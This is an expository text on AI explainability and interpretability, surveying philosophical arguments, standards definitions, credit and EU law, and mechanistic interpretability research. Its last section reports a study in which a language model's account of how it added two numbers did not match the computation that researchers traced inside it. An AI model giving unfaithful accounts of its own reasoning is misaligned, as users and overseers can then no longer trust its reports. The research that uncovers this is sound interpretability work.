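Erasmus and colleagues argue that the same kind of deduction for a model with billions of parameters would be extremely long but would still be an explanation. If a conclusion follows from a law, and someone replaces that law with a hundred smaller ones that together imply it, the conclusion still follows. The longer version may be a worse explanation, and harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They call this the indefeasibility of explanation, and conclude that when accuracy requires complexity, people lose understanding of the model, but it remains explainable.

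They use *interpretation* to mean deriving a more understandable explanation from an existing one. For the XOR network, one could replace the arithmetic with a sentence saying what each hidden unit does. An interpretation can be total or partial, global or local, and approximate or exact. LIME's linear surrogate would be a local, approximate one.

Erasmus and colleagues' view allows explanations to depend on people. They reject the idea that a mechanism is its own explanation, which would make every network explainable just by existing. They are concerned with the explanations that scientists give, each of which has an author and an intended audience. But whether the audience can understand an explanation is a separate question from whether it is one.

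If this is right, the definitional argument affects interpretability but not explainability. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, find the distinction "rather stipulative". Computer scientists work hard to make networks explainable, which would be odd if every network were already explainable. Beisbart and Räz also point out that researchers who want an interpretable model usually start with a model they don't understand, rather than an explanation they want to simplify.

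Both descriptions fit some cases. The older digitalis program that Swartout studied printed an accurate trace full of lists and reduction factors, and a physician needed someone to turn it into a sentence about lowering the dose, which is interpretation in Erasmus and colleagues' sense. Someone who can use a model only through a web interface has no such trace. Even a researcher who has the parameters and can deduce an output may be unable to answer the research question, such as whether the model uses background pixels to recognise huskies.

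Other writers use "interpretability" and "explainability" differently. Beisbart and Räz would treat them as equivalent and define both in terms of understanding. Chalmers reserves "explainability" for explanations addressed to ordinary people, so in his usage it depends on a human audience at least as much as interpretability does. The title of *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) makes a similar claim.

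The definitional charge therefore applies to whichever word a writer uses for *being understood by people*, but not to behavioural or mechanistic explanation as such. A correct account of every step in a large network would be a mechanistic explanation even if nobody could follow it, and a complete table of a model's outputs would be a behavioural explanation even if it were too long for anyone to finish reading.

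### Whether people need interpretability at all

Krishnan would regard much of this as unnecessary. She argues that because nobody has an adequate account of interpretability, nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few rules, amounts to it. She also thinks that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination. In her view, calling the lack of interpretability "the problem" therefore mistakes one possible solution for the problem and discourages people from looking for other solutions.

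Discrimination is a good example for her argument. Researchers found the racial disparity in the errors of COMPAS and CORELS by comparing error rates, without needing to read either model. A lender worried about discrimination could make the same comparison, which would be more useful than a general assurance that its model is interpretable.

Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues, in *What do algorithms explain?*, criticise a related pattern of reasoning, in which researchers claim that an algorithm gives a model some capability, such as interpretability, and then assume that this capability contributes to a goal, such as trust. Either the claim or the assumption can be wrong. In the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, showing people a simple model's weights helped them predict the model but did not help them catch its worst mistake. *A cold, technical decision-maker*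 (2020) reports growing recognition that transparency, explainability and interpretability do not adequately support their aims, such as challenging a decision. This objection applies to explainability as much as to interpretability.

Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick". They argue that understanding a model may be valuable in itself, and that even if it is only a means, it may be useful for many ends, as money is. Erasmus and colleagues find her claim about other solutions compelling, but they don't think it follows that people should stop trying to define interpretability.

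The comparison with money explains why understanding is most useful where people have not yet identified everything that could go wrong, a point that Krishnan's proposal leaves out. Doshi-Velez and Kim also thought explanations necessary in such cases. A person who knows what to test for can often test for it directly, but the researchers on the pneumonia project did not know to check whether the model would send asthma patients home until they read a rule in which asthma lowered the risk of death.

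Krishnan's advice is still good when the goal is known. For example, a hospital that asks for "an interpretable model" may get a short list of rules without any evidence that it helps doctors make better decisions. The hospital would do better to state that doctors should be able to spot a certain kind of error, and then measure whether they can.

### The demand form

The other form of the argument concerns the people who ask for explanations:

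1. When people ask someone to explain a decision, they want that person's reasons, such as what the person believed and was trying to achieve.
2. People ask models for the same kind of explanation.
3. They do this because they picture the model as a human decision-maker.
4. A model has no reasons of this kind.
5. The demand for interpretability therefore rests on an anthropomorphic mistake.

*Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a guide to the responsible use of AI, is a clear case of premise 2. It distinguishes four dimensions of human reasoning and maintains that explanations of what AI systems do must include all of them. It reasons that people build these systems to serve human objectives and to take over mental work in everyday social life, so the people affected need to make sense of the outputs in terms of that role. For example, when a bank replaces a loan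 officer with a program, customers who are turned down still want to know why. This justification does not involve picturing the systems as human.

Beisbart and Räz suggest that a right to an explanation is mostly a right to a justification, because people affected by a decision want to know the reasons that support it. The customers may therefore be questioning the bank rather than its program, and the bank can be asked for reasons whether or not the program has any. Similarly, when MYCIN's users wanted to know why age mattered for tetracycline, the physicians who supplied the rule could have explained the drug's effect on children's teeth without anyone attributing a belief to MYCIN.

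Many other requests for explanation have nothing to do with reasons. The graduate students learned from LIME's explanations that the wolf and husky classifier relied on snow. An engineer can act on this by collecting photographs of wolves on grass, without asking what the classifier believed. Premise 2 is therefore true of only some requests for explanation.

Premise 3 is a claim about psychology, and the case for explanations does not depend on it. One could test it by showing two groups the same decisions, telling one group that a humanlike assistant made them and the other that a formula did, and comparing what explanations the groups ask for. The result might go against the argument, because if Watson is right that people trust machines that seem like experts, people who picture a model as human may ask for less explanation.

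Premise 4 is also disputed, since Dennett would allow talk of a machine's reasons wherever such talk predicts its behaviour well. But the argument fails even if premise 4 is true. When people want a justification from the bank, or want to find a fault in the program, their demand makes sense whether or not the program has reasons.

### How people explain things to one another

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, which appeared as a preprint in 2017 and in a journal in 2019, draws on philosophy, cognitive science and social science to describe how people explain things. It might seem to support the demand form, since it uses explanations between people as a guide to explanations of machines. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, summarises Miller's main findings:

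- People ask for explanations with a contrast in mind. They want to know why one thing happened instead of another.
- They select a few causes, in a biased way, from a number that may be infinite.
- Citing causes works better than citing probabilities.
- Explaining is social. A person explains something in the light of what the listener seems to believe already.

Sarkar's example is a boy who has eaten his brother's dessert. When his mother asks why, he could truthfully say "Because I was hungry," but that would miss the point. Each boy was supposed to have his own dessert, and she wants a moral justification for his taking his brother's. "Because he stole a sausage from me first" would at least answer her question.

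The part about contrast applies to machines without the part about morals. CORELS's rules predict an arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences. If he asks why they predict an arrest for him but not for his 30-year-old cousin, who also has two prior offences, the answer is his age. If he asks why they predict an arrest for him but not for a 23-year-old friend with no prior offences, the answer is his record. Both answers are correct, though they leave out most of the three-line list, and neither attributes a belief to the rules.

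A program can also adapt to what its user already knows without having beliefs about the user. XPLAIN's advisor gave a shorter answer about calcium just after explaining potassium, because Swartout had designed it to point out the parallel. Miller's findings describe the people who receive explanations, so designers can apply them without assuming anything about the machine's mind.

*XALIGN* (2026) attributes to Miller the criticism that research on explainable AI often overlooks these habits in favour of complete accounts that are faithful to the model. But designers who simply give people what they find natural risk making explanations less faithful, because they may choose the causes that users expect and leave out the one that mattered. An explanation that mentions the dog's ears is selective and easy to accept, but misleading if the classifier relied on the snow. Designers should select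 causes only after someone has established what the model depends on.

Such explanations more plausibly lead to anthropomorphism than start from it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* warns about this effect. A customer who reads "we refused this loan because your debts are high compared with your income" knows that a bank is speaking, but one who reads "I was worried about your debts" on a screen may start to imagine someone worrying.

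### Explaining decisions in everyday mental terms

John Zerilli defended explanations of this more human kind in 2022. He argued that a suitable model for explaining the decisions of machine-learning systems is folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining behaviour by beliefs, desires and intentions. People explain one another's behaviour this way without knowing what neurons are doing, so Zerilli held that an explanation can be worth having even if it doesn't describe the underlying computation.

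In this defence, Zerilli accepts part of the demand form. He agrees that the explanations resemble those people give of one another, but denies that the resemblance is a mistake. His position is close to Dennett's intentional stance and has the same strengths and limits.

A user can derive predictions from the sentence "The model refused her because it considered her debts too high." With lower debts and everything else the same, the model should approve her, and it should refuse similar applicants with similar debts. If those predictions hold, the sentence works as a behavioural explanation in mental vocabulary. "Considered" adds nothing the user could test, but it makes the sentence shorter and more familiar than a list of weights.

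The sentence gives no reliable information about mechanism. The model may have no component that represents debt, just as Dennett's chess program had none that represented getting the queen out early. An engineer who wants to change only how the model handles debt can't tell from the sentence where to look. The sentence can also fail as a behavioural explanation, for instance if the model's score falls as debts rise to a certain point, then rises as they grow further. People may be slow to notice this, because they expect someone who worries about large debts to worry more about larger ones.

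*Explaining Explanations* describes a tradeoff between interpretability and completeness. A full list of operations is complete but unreadable, while a description simple enough to read may not predict much. Gilpin and colleagues want researchers to offer explanations at several levels of detail and to judge a method by the whole range. The shortest explanation could then be a folk-psychological sentence, provided that anyone who doubted it could ask for more detail. Sarkar adds that because people can take in only so much, an explanation of a larger model has to leave out a larger share of what the model does.

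### Whether people face a lower standard

In 2019 Zerilli and several colleagues argued that human decisions are opaque too, and that it is a double standard to accept a few stated reasons from a judge or a doctor but require much more of a machine. Erasmus and colleagues mention this argument as one of the common grounds for denying that opaque medical AI is a special problem.

There is good evidence that human decisions are opaque. Clancey's physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed. Sarkar points out that people can't observe their own neurons, have imperfect memories and are influenced by things they don't notice. They also choose their explanations for effect. Yet he thinks everyday explanations mostly serve their purpose. An employee who says she was late because her bus was cancelled has explained enough without anyone examining her unconscious motives.

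Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) had already answered a similar argument, that it is pointless to require interpretability of machines if people lack it. Lipton replied that every speaker at the conference he was attending could explain why they had submitted a paper and how they expected it to lead to a trip to California. People may lie, and their explanations may be incomplete, but he thought that dismissing all such explanations went against common sense.

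He also conceded that human decision-makers are neither transparent nor decomposable. By his account, people and linear models are interpretable in nearly opposite senses. People can usually give reasons for their decisions even though the mechanism behind them is hidden, while a small linear model has a mechanism that can be inspected but gives no reasons. Calling both opaque, or only one of them, hides this difference.

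Uwe Peters gave another reason in 2023 for treating the two differently. People often regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they give. Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant that she refused him because he had changed jobs twice in a year, when really she disliked his manner. She now has some motive to treat the next such applicant the same way, and her colleagues can object if she doesn't, so her explanation may become more accurate after she gives it.

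An explanation from LIME has no such effect on the model. The surrogate 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 6 approximates x1·x2 near (2, 3), but publishing it does not make the model behave that way at (4, 5). A user who reads the weights as a policy, like the loan officer's statement, will expect a consistency the model does not have.

Peters's reply is strongest against post-hoc explanations of black boxes. CORELS's rules need no self-regulation, because the rules that explain one prediction also determine later ones. Developers could also partly regulate a model from outside by stating the reasons it should follow and correcting it when it departs from them. The contrast with people is also a matter of degree, since an admissions officer who cites "leadership" to disguise discrimination regulates little beyond what he says. How often giving reasons changes what people later do is an empirical question.

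A chatbot is a harder case because a reason it gives for an answer becomes part of the text from which it computes later answers in the same conversation, and so may influence them. Unless someone stores the reason or trains the model on it, this effect ends with the conversation, and the reason does not commit the model to anything when it answers the next customer.

The double-standard argument also overlooks that models can be tested in a way that people can't. Watson doubted that automated decisions were much easier to scrutinise than human ones, given models with millions of parameters, and Sarkar thinks that full access to those parameters may help little. But an investigator can rerun a model thousands of times with one input changed, whereas nobody can ask a loan officer to decide the same case again with no memory of it and only the applicant's race changed. It is therefore not a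 double standard to ask for this evidence about the model and not about the loan officer.

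## 2020 to 2026: competing definitions in standards, law and research

A hospital or bank that buys an "explainable" model needs to know what the seller has promised. Standards bodies define interpretability and explainability as separate properties, but they disagree about which word refers to which property. Laws on automated decisions specify what an organisation has to tell people, and rarely depend on either word. An explanation of the model's behaviour is often enough to satisfy them.

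### The same distinction with the words exchanged

ISO and IEC, two international bodies that write technical standards together, published *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a technical report for software testers. It defines interpretability as the "level of understanding how the underlying (AI) technology works", and explainability as the level of understanding how a system "came up with a given result".

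These definitions differ mostly in scope. Someone who knows that the XOR lookup program compares each input with four stored rows understands how it works, while someone who knows that it returned 1 for (1, 0) because the matching row holds a 1 understands how it reached a given result. Both kinds of knowledge are mechanistic, but a tester could read the definition of explainability more loosely and accept a behavioural statement, such as that the output would have been 0 if x1 had been 0.

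Five months later, Broniatowski (2021) defined the words differently in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He defined an explanation as a description of the mechanism that led to an output, and an interpretation as relating the output to the system's purpose and to what its user wants. In his example of a car's check-engine light, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregularities in the fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

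Understanding how the technology works is therefore interpretability in the ISO/IEC guidelines and explainability for Broniatowski. The guidelines have no term for the driver's conclusion. A buyer who asks for an "interpretable" system could receive a description of its architecture under the ISO/IEC definition or a plain-language recommendation under Broniatowski's.

### Gist and verbatim representations

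Broniatowski took his distinction from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory of how people use information. According to the theory, people form several mental representations of the same information at once. A *verbatim* representation keeps the detail, such as a 6.1342% chance of rain. A *gist* representation keeps a simple meaning that matters to the decision, such as "essentially no chance of rain". People prefer to decide with the least precise representation that still separates their options. If comparing "some" with "none" doesn't separate the options, comparing "more" with "less" might, and otherwise people may need the exact numbers.

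A gist is simple, but forming a good one can take expertise. Broniatowski imagines several classifiers that detect malicious behaviour online. One is right 52.4% of the time, and a computer scientist who knows that the two classes are equally common will see that this is hardly better than tossing a coin. A novice might rank last another that is right only 26.7% of the time, but reversing its answers would make it right 73.3% of the time, so it has learned something useful.

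Explanations are closer to the verbatim end, because they describe a process in detail regardless of what the result means to anyone. Suppose a model estimates that a patient with a sore throat has a 5% to 10% chance of a bacterial illness, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation lists the patient's symptoms and shows how the model multiplies each by its weight and adds up the results. The interpretation is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have uncomfortable side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance.

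The model's weights contain nothing about side effects or resistance. That part of the interpretation justifies the advice, just as tooth blackening justifies MYCIN's tetracycline rule, and a physician can assess it without learning anything about the model. Broniatowski notes that an expert might still prescribe the antibiotics to be safe.

He also describes a model that recommends rejecting an application to rent a home. The interpretation is that the applicant has no rental history and can solve the problem by building one. This implies that a longer history would have improved the result, so it can be false. If the model had relied on the applicant's postcode instead, the interpretation would be just as simple and meaningful, but the advice would be useless. Someone has to test this kind of interpretation against the model before passing it on.

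Broniatowski concludes that designers should give different users different information. An engineer who is debugging the rental model needs to know how it works, but its equations would confuse most applicants. He cites the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which seeing a model's weights could make people worse at correcting its mistakes. Fuzzy-trace theory draws on decades of experiments, but he cites only preliminary data for the distinction between explanation and interpretation.

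### Official definitions since 2021

NIST's usage has varied. Five months after Broniatowski's report, NIST (2021) published four principles for explainable AI, under which an explainable system should provide "evidence or reasons for outcomes and processes". Here "explainable" covers both behavioural and mechanistic accounts, since reasons for an outcome can be behavioural and evidence about a process is more likely to be mechanistic.

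NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework from January 2023, refers readers to both documents but follows Broniatowski's definitions. It defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. According to the framework, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system made a decision, and interpretability "why" it made the decision and what that means to the user.

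The last pairing combines two questions that the car example separates, "Why did the light come on?" and "What should I do about it?", which have different answers. NIST suggests that developers can often improve interpretability by describing why a system made a particular prediction. A list of the most influential inputs would fit that suggestion, even if the user still did not know what to do with the prediction. Users who typed WHY into MYCIN faced a similar ambiguity. NIST is now revising the framework, so its definitions may change.

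The technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It therefore uses "explainability" as an umbrella term, defined as the property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour". A committee on AI prepared the specification, whereas a committee on software engineering had prepared the 2020 guidelines. ISO/IEC's catalogue lists the 2020 guidelines as published, so a supplier can cite either document.

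In the March 2025 draft of the specification, ISO/IEC distinguished two things that the word "reasons" can include: a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the system's decision, and a *justification*, which is sufficient for choosing the decision but does not identify what affected it. Expressing either one in a way that people can understand counts as an explanation.

Suppose a bank's model rejects an applicant because of frequent job changes, and the applicant also has debts that would be reason enough to reject them. Citing the job changes gives a rationale, and citing the debts gives a justification. Both are explanations under the draft, but only the rationale is faithful to the model.

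The draft also uses "closed box" for a black box that shows outsiders only its outputs, and "opaque box" for one whose decision process is not represented in an intelligible form.

### Usage in research

Researchers are no more consistent. Rudin, for example, reserves "interpretable" for transparent models and uses "explainable" for black boxes with a second model added to explain them. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a paper that proposes a common framework for explanation methods, finds three broad positions:

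- Interpretability comes first. If a model's internal mechanisms are transparent, it can explain its outputs by default.
- Explainability is the stronger property. An explainable model is interpretable by default, but an interpretable model may not yield a valid explanation, which often has to be causal.
- The words are interchangeable.

The first two positions may seem to contradict each other only because their supporters mean different things by "explain". CORELS's rules predict an arrest for a 23-year-old with two prior offences, and anyone can find the rule that produced this prediction. In that sense the rules explain the prediction automatically. But someone who wants a causal explanation may be asking why people of that age with that record are arrested so often, which the rules don't explain.

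Zhong's own definitions separate understanding from communication. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, such as a model or an account of it. Explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event or outcome understandable. For example, an analyst interprets a model and explains it to a user, who then interprets the explanation, perhaps not as the analyst intended. ISO/IEC's draft makes a similar distinction, in which an explanation expresses reasons and an interpretation is the result of understanding them.

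This division helps identify where an explanation went wrong, but it is separate from the distinction between behaviour and mechanism, because an analyst can interpret and communicate either. Zhong also cautions that the literature review behind the three positions was selective, so it cannot show how common each one is.

| Source | Year | Interpretability | Explainability | Which question each word answers |
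|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | 2018 | A model's form is constrained so that people can understand it or so that it respects knowledge of the subject | A second model explains a black box | Interpretability: mechanistic. Explainability: usually behavioural |
| ISO/IEC, TR 29119-11 | 2020 | Understanding how the technology works | Understanding how the system reached a given result | Interpretability: mechanistic. Explainability: either, for one result |
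| Broniatowski, NIST IR 8367 | 2021 | What an output means to its user, given the system's purpose | The mechanism that led to the output | Interpretability: neither, though it may imply behavioural claims. Explainability: mechanistic |
| NIST, AI RMF 1.0 | 2023 | What an output means, and why the system produced it | The mechanisms underlying the system's operation | Interpretability: partly behavioural. Explainability: mechanistic |
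| ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | 2025 | Included under explainability | An audience can comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour | Either |
| Zhong | 2026 | An observer can derive a meaningful understanding | Someone can construct and communicate an account | Either, for both words |

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to know why a lender turned them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the lender to disclose the "principal reasons" and, in wording that Broniatowski quotes, to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A very short behavioural explanation can satisfy this requirement. Under the regulation's official commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence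 was too short.

Regulation B does require the explanation to be faithful. The bank that cited debts when its model had relied on job changes would have broken the rule, although it would have given an explanation under ISO/IEC's draft definition. Some attribution methods could cause the same problem by accident. When two inputs are always equal in the data and the model ignores one of them, Lundberg and Lee's version of SHAP credits both. A lender that listed the ignored input in a refusal letter would be citing a factor that its model had not scored.

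Lenders also have some freedom in choosing which reasons are the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for credit-scoring systems. The lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for length of employment and 15 for existing debts. Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, who averaged 14 and 25, the shortfalls are 4 and 10, so debts are the main reason. Compared with all applicants, who averaged 26 and 27, the shortfalls are 16 and 12, so length of employment is the main reason. Both answers are faithful to the scorecard, but they differ because they use different baselines, as the Shapley values for x1·x2 did. A neural network doesn't award separate points for each factor, so a lender using one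 must also choose an attribution method, which gives the lender more freedom to choose the reasons.

### The EU Court of Justice on credit scores

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" in Recital 71. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. On 27 February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice found such a right in Article 15, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

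An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer could require a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data to reach the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

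The Court suggested that a behavioural explanation could be sufficient, although "procedure and principles" sounds like a request for the mechanism. A company might tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Even a complete mechanistic explanation could be insufficient. For example, the nine parameters of the XOR network fully describe how it works, but most people would learn less from them than from the sentence "With x1 = 0 the output would have been 0."

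A single attribution score might not be enough either. In the invented example of the lender that scored applicants by their savings, an applicant may be unable to tell from the attribution score whether saving more would have helped.

The Court also ruled that if a company claims the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

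### Articles 13 and 86 of the EU AI Act

Zhong points out that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires the same kind of explanation for every output. The AI Act also sets different duties for different audiences. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to "interpret" its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that cover matters such as the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output.

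"Interpret" here has a meaning close to Broniatowski's. A bank that buys a credit model needs to know what a score of 620 means, for which applicants the score is unreliable, and what it should not use the score for. Behavioural explanations and test results can probably provide this, but an attribution for each decision would not be enough without information about accuracy and risks. The text does not require the provider to reverse-engineer a neural network.

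These duties were due to apply to many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products covered by EU safety legislation.

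Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can generally obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that used the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III to make a decision affecting them. The explanations cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. As Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out, it applies even when a human was involved in the decision, whereas the GDPR's provision on automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means.

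A behavioural explanation of the model would therefore satisfy only part of Article 86. Suppose a loan officer refuses a loan after seeing the applicant's score from the model. The bank could explain that the applicant's debts had lowered the score. It would also have to explain how it used the score, for example whether the officer could override it, and what else counted in the decision. Even a complete mechanistic explanation of the model would not include this information, because the information concerns the bank's procedure.

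The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear. *Digital Omnibus AI*, an overview by another law firm, SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the new dates as applying to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Article 13. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this description its original date of 2 August 2026 has not changed. But the postponed sections also include Article 6, which defines high-risk systems. A bank could therefore argue that no system is high-risk for the purposes of Article 86 until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.

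## 2020 to 2026: tracing the computation inside neural networks

None of these laws clearly requires anyone to reverse-engineer a neural network. Researchers began trying to do so for their own reasons, in a field called mechanistic interpretability. Rudin reserves the word "interpretability" for transparent models, but these researchers use it in almost the opposite sense, for trying to work out what a black box computes after it has been trained.

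Davies and Khakzar describe how the meaning of "interpretation" shifted. When most neural networks were classifiers, people mainly wanted to know why a network had produced a particular label, and "interpretation" usually meant a saliency map or another feature attribution. Some researchers were already studying what individual units responded to, but their work got less attention. Training on huge amounts of text gives large language models abilities that nobody specified, so researchers wanted to know what these models had learned. They compared the task to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which means recovering its logic from the machine instructions alone. A neural network is harder to reverse-engineer in one respect, because nobody ever wrote a readable version of it.

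Davies and Khakzar also compare the shift to one in psychology. In the 1950s, behaviourists tried to explain what people do entirely by stimulus and response. They could not explain language learning or working memory well, and in the 1960s many psychologists turned to mental representations and how people process them. Neural network researchers have an advantage over psychologists because they can record every unit and change any of them.

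Davies and Khakzar divide the new research into semantic interpretation, the study of what a network represents, and algorithmic interpretation, the study of what it does with those representations. For the nine-parameter XOR network, a semantic interpretation is "the second hidden unit is active only when both inputs are 1," and an algorithmic one is "the network counts the 1s and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1." Davies and Khakzar write "interpretation" instead of "interpretability" because "interpretability" suggests that the network is already readable.

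### What a mechanism adds to testing

The philosophers Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that methods such as LIME can't provide the understanding that safety requires. They accept that LIME helps people choose between classifiers, and that counterfactual explanations help people who want a different decision. But each method answers a narrow question in a particular context, and they don't think any number of such answers will explain how the system works.

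They want researchers to study a network as biologists study an organism, by breaking an ability into simpler functions, finding the parts that perform each one, and then working out how the parts produce the ability together.

One of their examples is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. When someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A saliency map could highlight the label but not explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, one can predict that other labels will cause similar mistakes.

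Anyone who thought to put a label on an apple could have found the mistake by testing. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers choose which tests to run, which is valuable when there are too many possible inputs to try them all. But a few neurons that respond to both words and pictures explain only a small part of the whole system.

### Features, circuits and interventions

An internal feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that researchers treat as representing something, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of features or units, together with the connections between them, that produces part of the network's behaviour. An intervention is a change to the network's internal activity while it runs. Researchers use interventions to test whether a feature affects the output or is only correlated with it.

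Individual units often make poor features because many respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own combination of unit activities. For example, two units could represent three features as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only one feature is active at a time, the two numbers together identify it, even though each unit responds to more than one feature.

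A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover such features. It rewrites each pattern of activity *x* as a sum of directions from a long list,

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where each *d* is a direction, each *z* is the strength of a feature, and most of the strengths are zero. Its training minimises

(squared error in reconstructing *x*) + λ × (sum of the strengths).

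In the two-unit example, the activity (2, 0) is the first direction at strength 2, with the other two at zero. The autoencoder doesn't name the directions it finds, so a researcher or another language model labels each feature after reading the texts on which it is most active.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a related method from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers train a set of features to imitate part of a language model's computation, not just redescribe its activity, and then substitute the features for that part to make a "replacement model". Their best replacement for an 18-layer test model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. These prompts were somewhat difficult, because the researchers kept only those that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

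To study one prompt, they add correction terms that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features and the other terms, where

contribution of feature *s* to feature *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight of the connection from *s* to *t*).

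If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2, and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 1.5, the "Dallas" feature contributes 3 to the "Texas" feature. A diagram of these contributions is called an attribution graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the least influential parts of the graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

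The graph is only a hypothesis about the original model. The corrections guarantee that the replacement model's outputs match the original's, but the replacement could reach them by different steps. The graph also doesn't explain why the original model's attention moved information from one word to another.

### Finding a feature, changing it and measuring the output

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they gave it the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continued with "Austin". It might have worked out that the state was Texas, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. They tested this as follows:

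1. They found a group of features in the attribution graph that lay between "Dallas" and "Austin", and labelled it "Texas" after reading other texts on which the features were active.
2. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found the corresponding "California" features.
3. They ran the original prompt about Dallas again, but suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones.
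4. They measured the output, which changed to "Sacramento", the capital of California.

If the model had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced Sacramento. Other interventions supported the same account. Suppressing the "Dallas" features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the features for naming a capital made it produce words that were not capitals. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used that route and the one through Texas at the same time.

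Interventions can also mislead. Lindsey and colleagues suppress a feature by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, which may put the model in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Their technique also fixes some of the effects on other features in advance. They therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

### How the model added 36 and 59

The same researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They recorded each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features were active whenever the numbers had particular last digits, and others whenever the numbers fell within a rough range.

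For 36 + 59, the attribution graph contains two main parallel paths. On one, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

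When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its output described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

| | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The output is 95, the correct sum. |
| Mechanism | One path estimates the size of the sum while another finds its last digit. |
| Self-description | The model added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. |

The self-description is partly right, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9. It also justifies the answer, because anyone who follows those steps will get 95. But it is an unfaithful account of how the model computed 95, because the researchers traced the model's first answer in the same conversation and found the parallel paths rather than carrying.

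Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the method taught in schools. Its ability to add came from parameter adjustments that improved its predictions, and nothing in that process required the method it uses to match the one it describes.

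The difference could affect which mistakes the model makes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. If the model's rough path overestimated the sum by ten, the model could output 105, which has the right last digit but wouldn't result from forgetting to carry.

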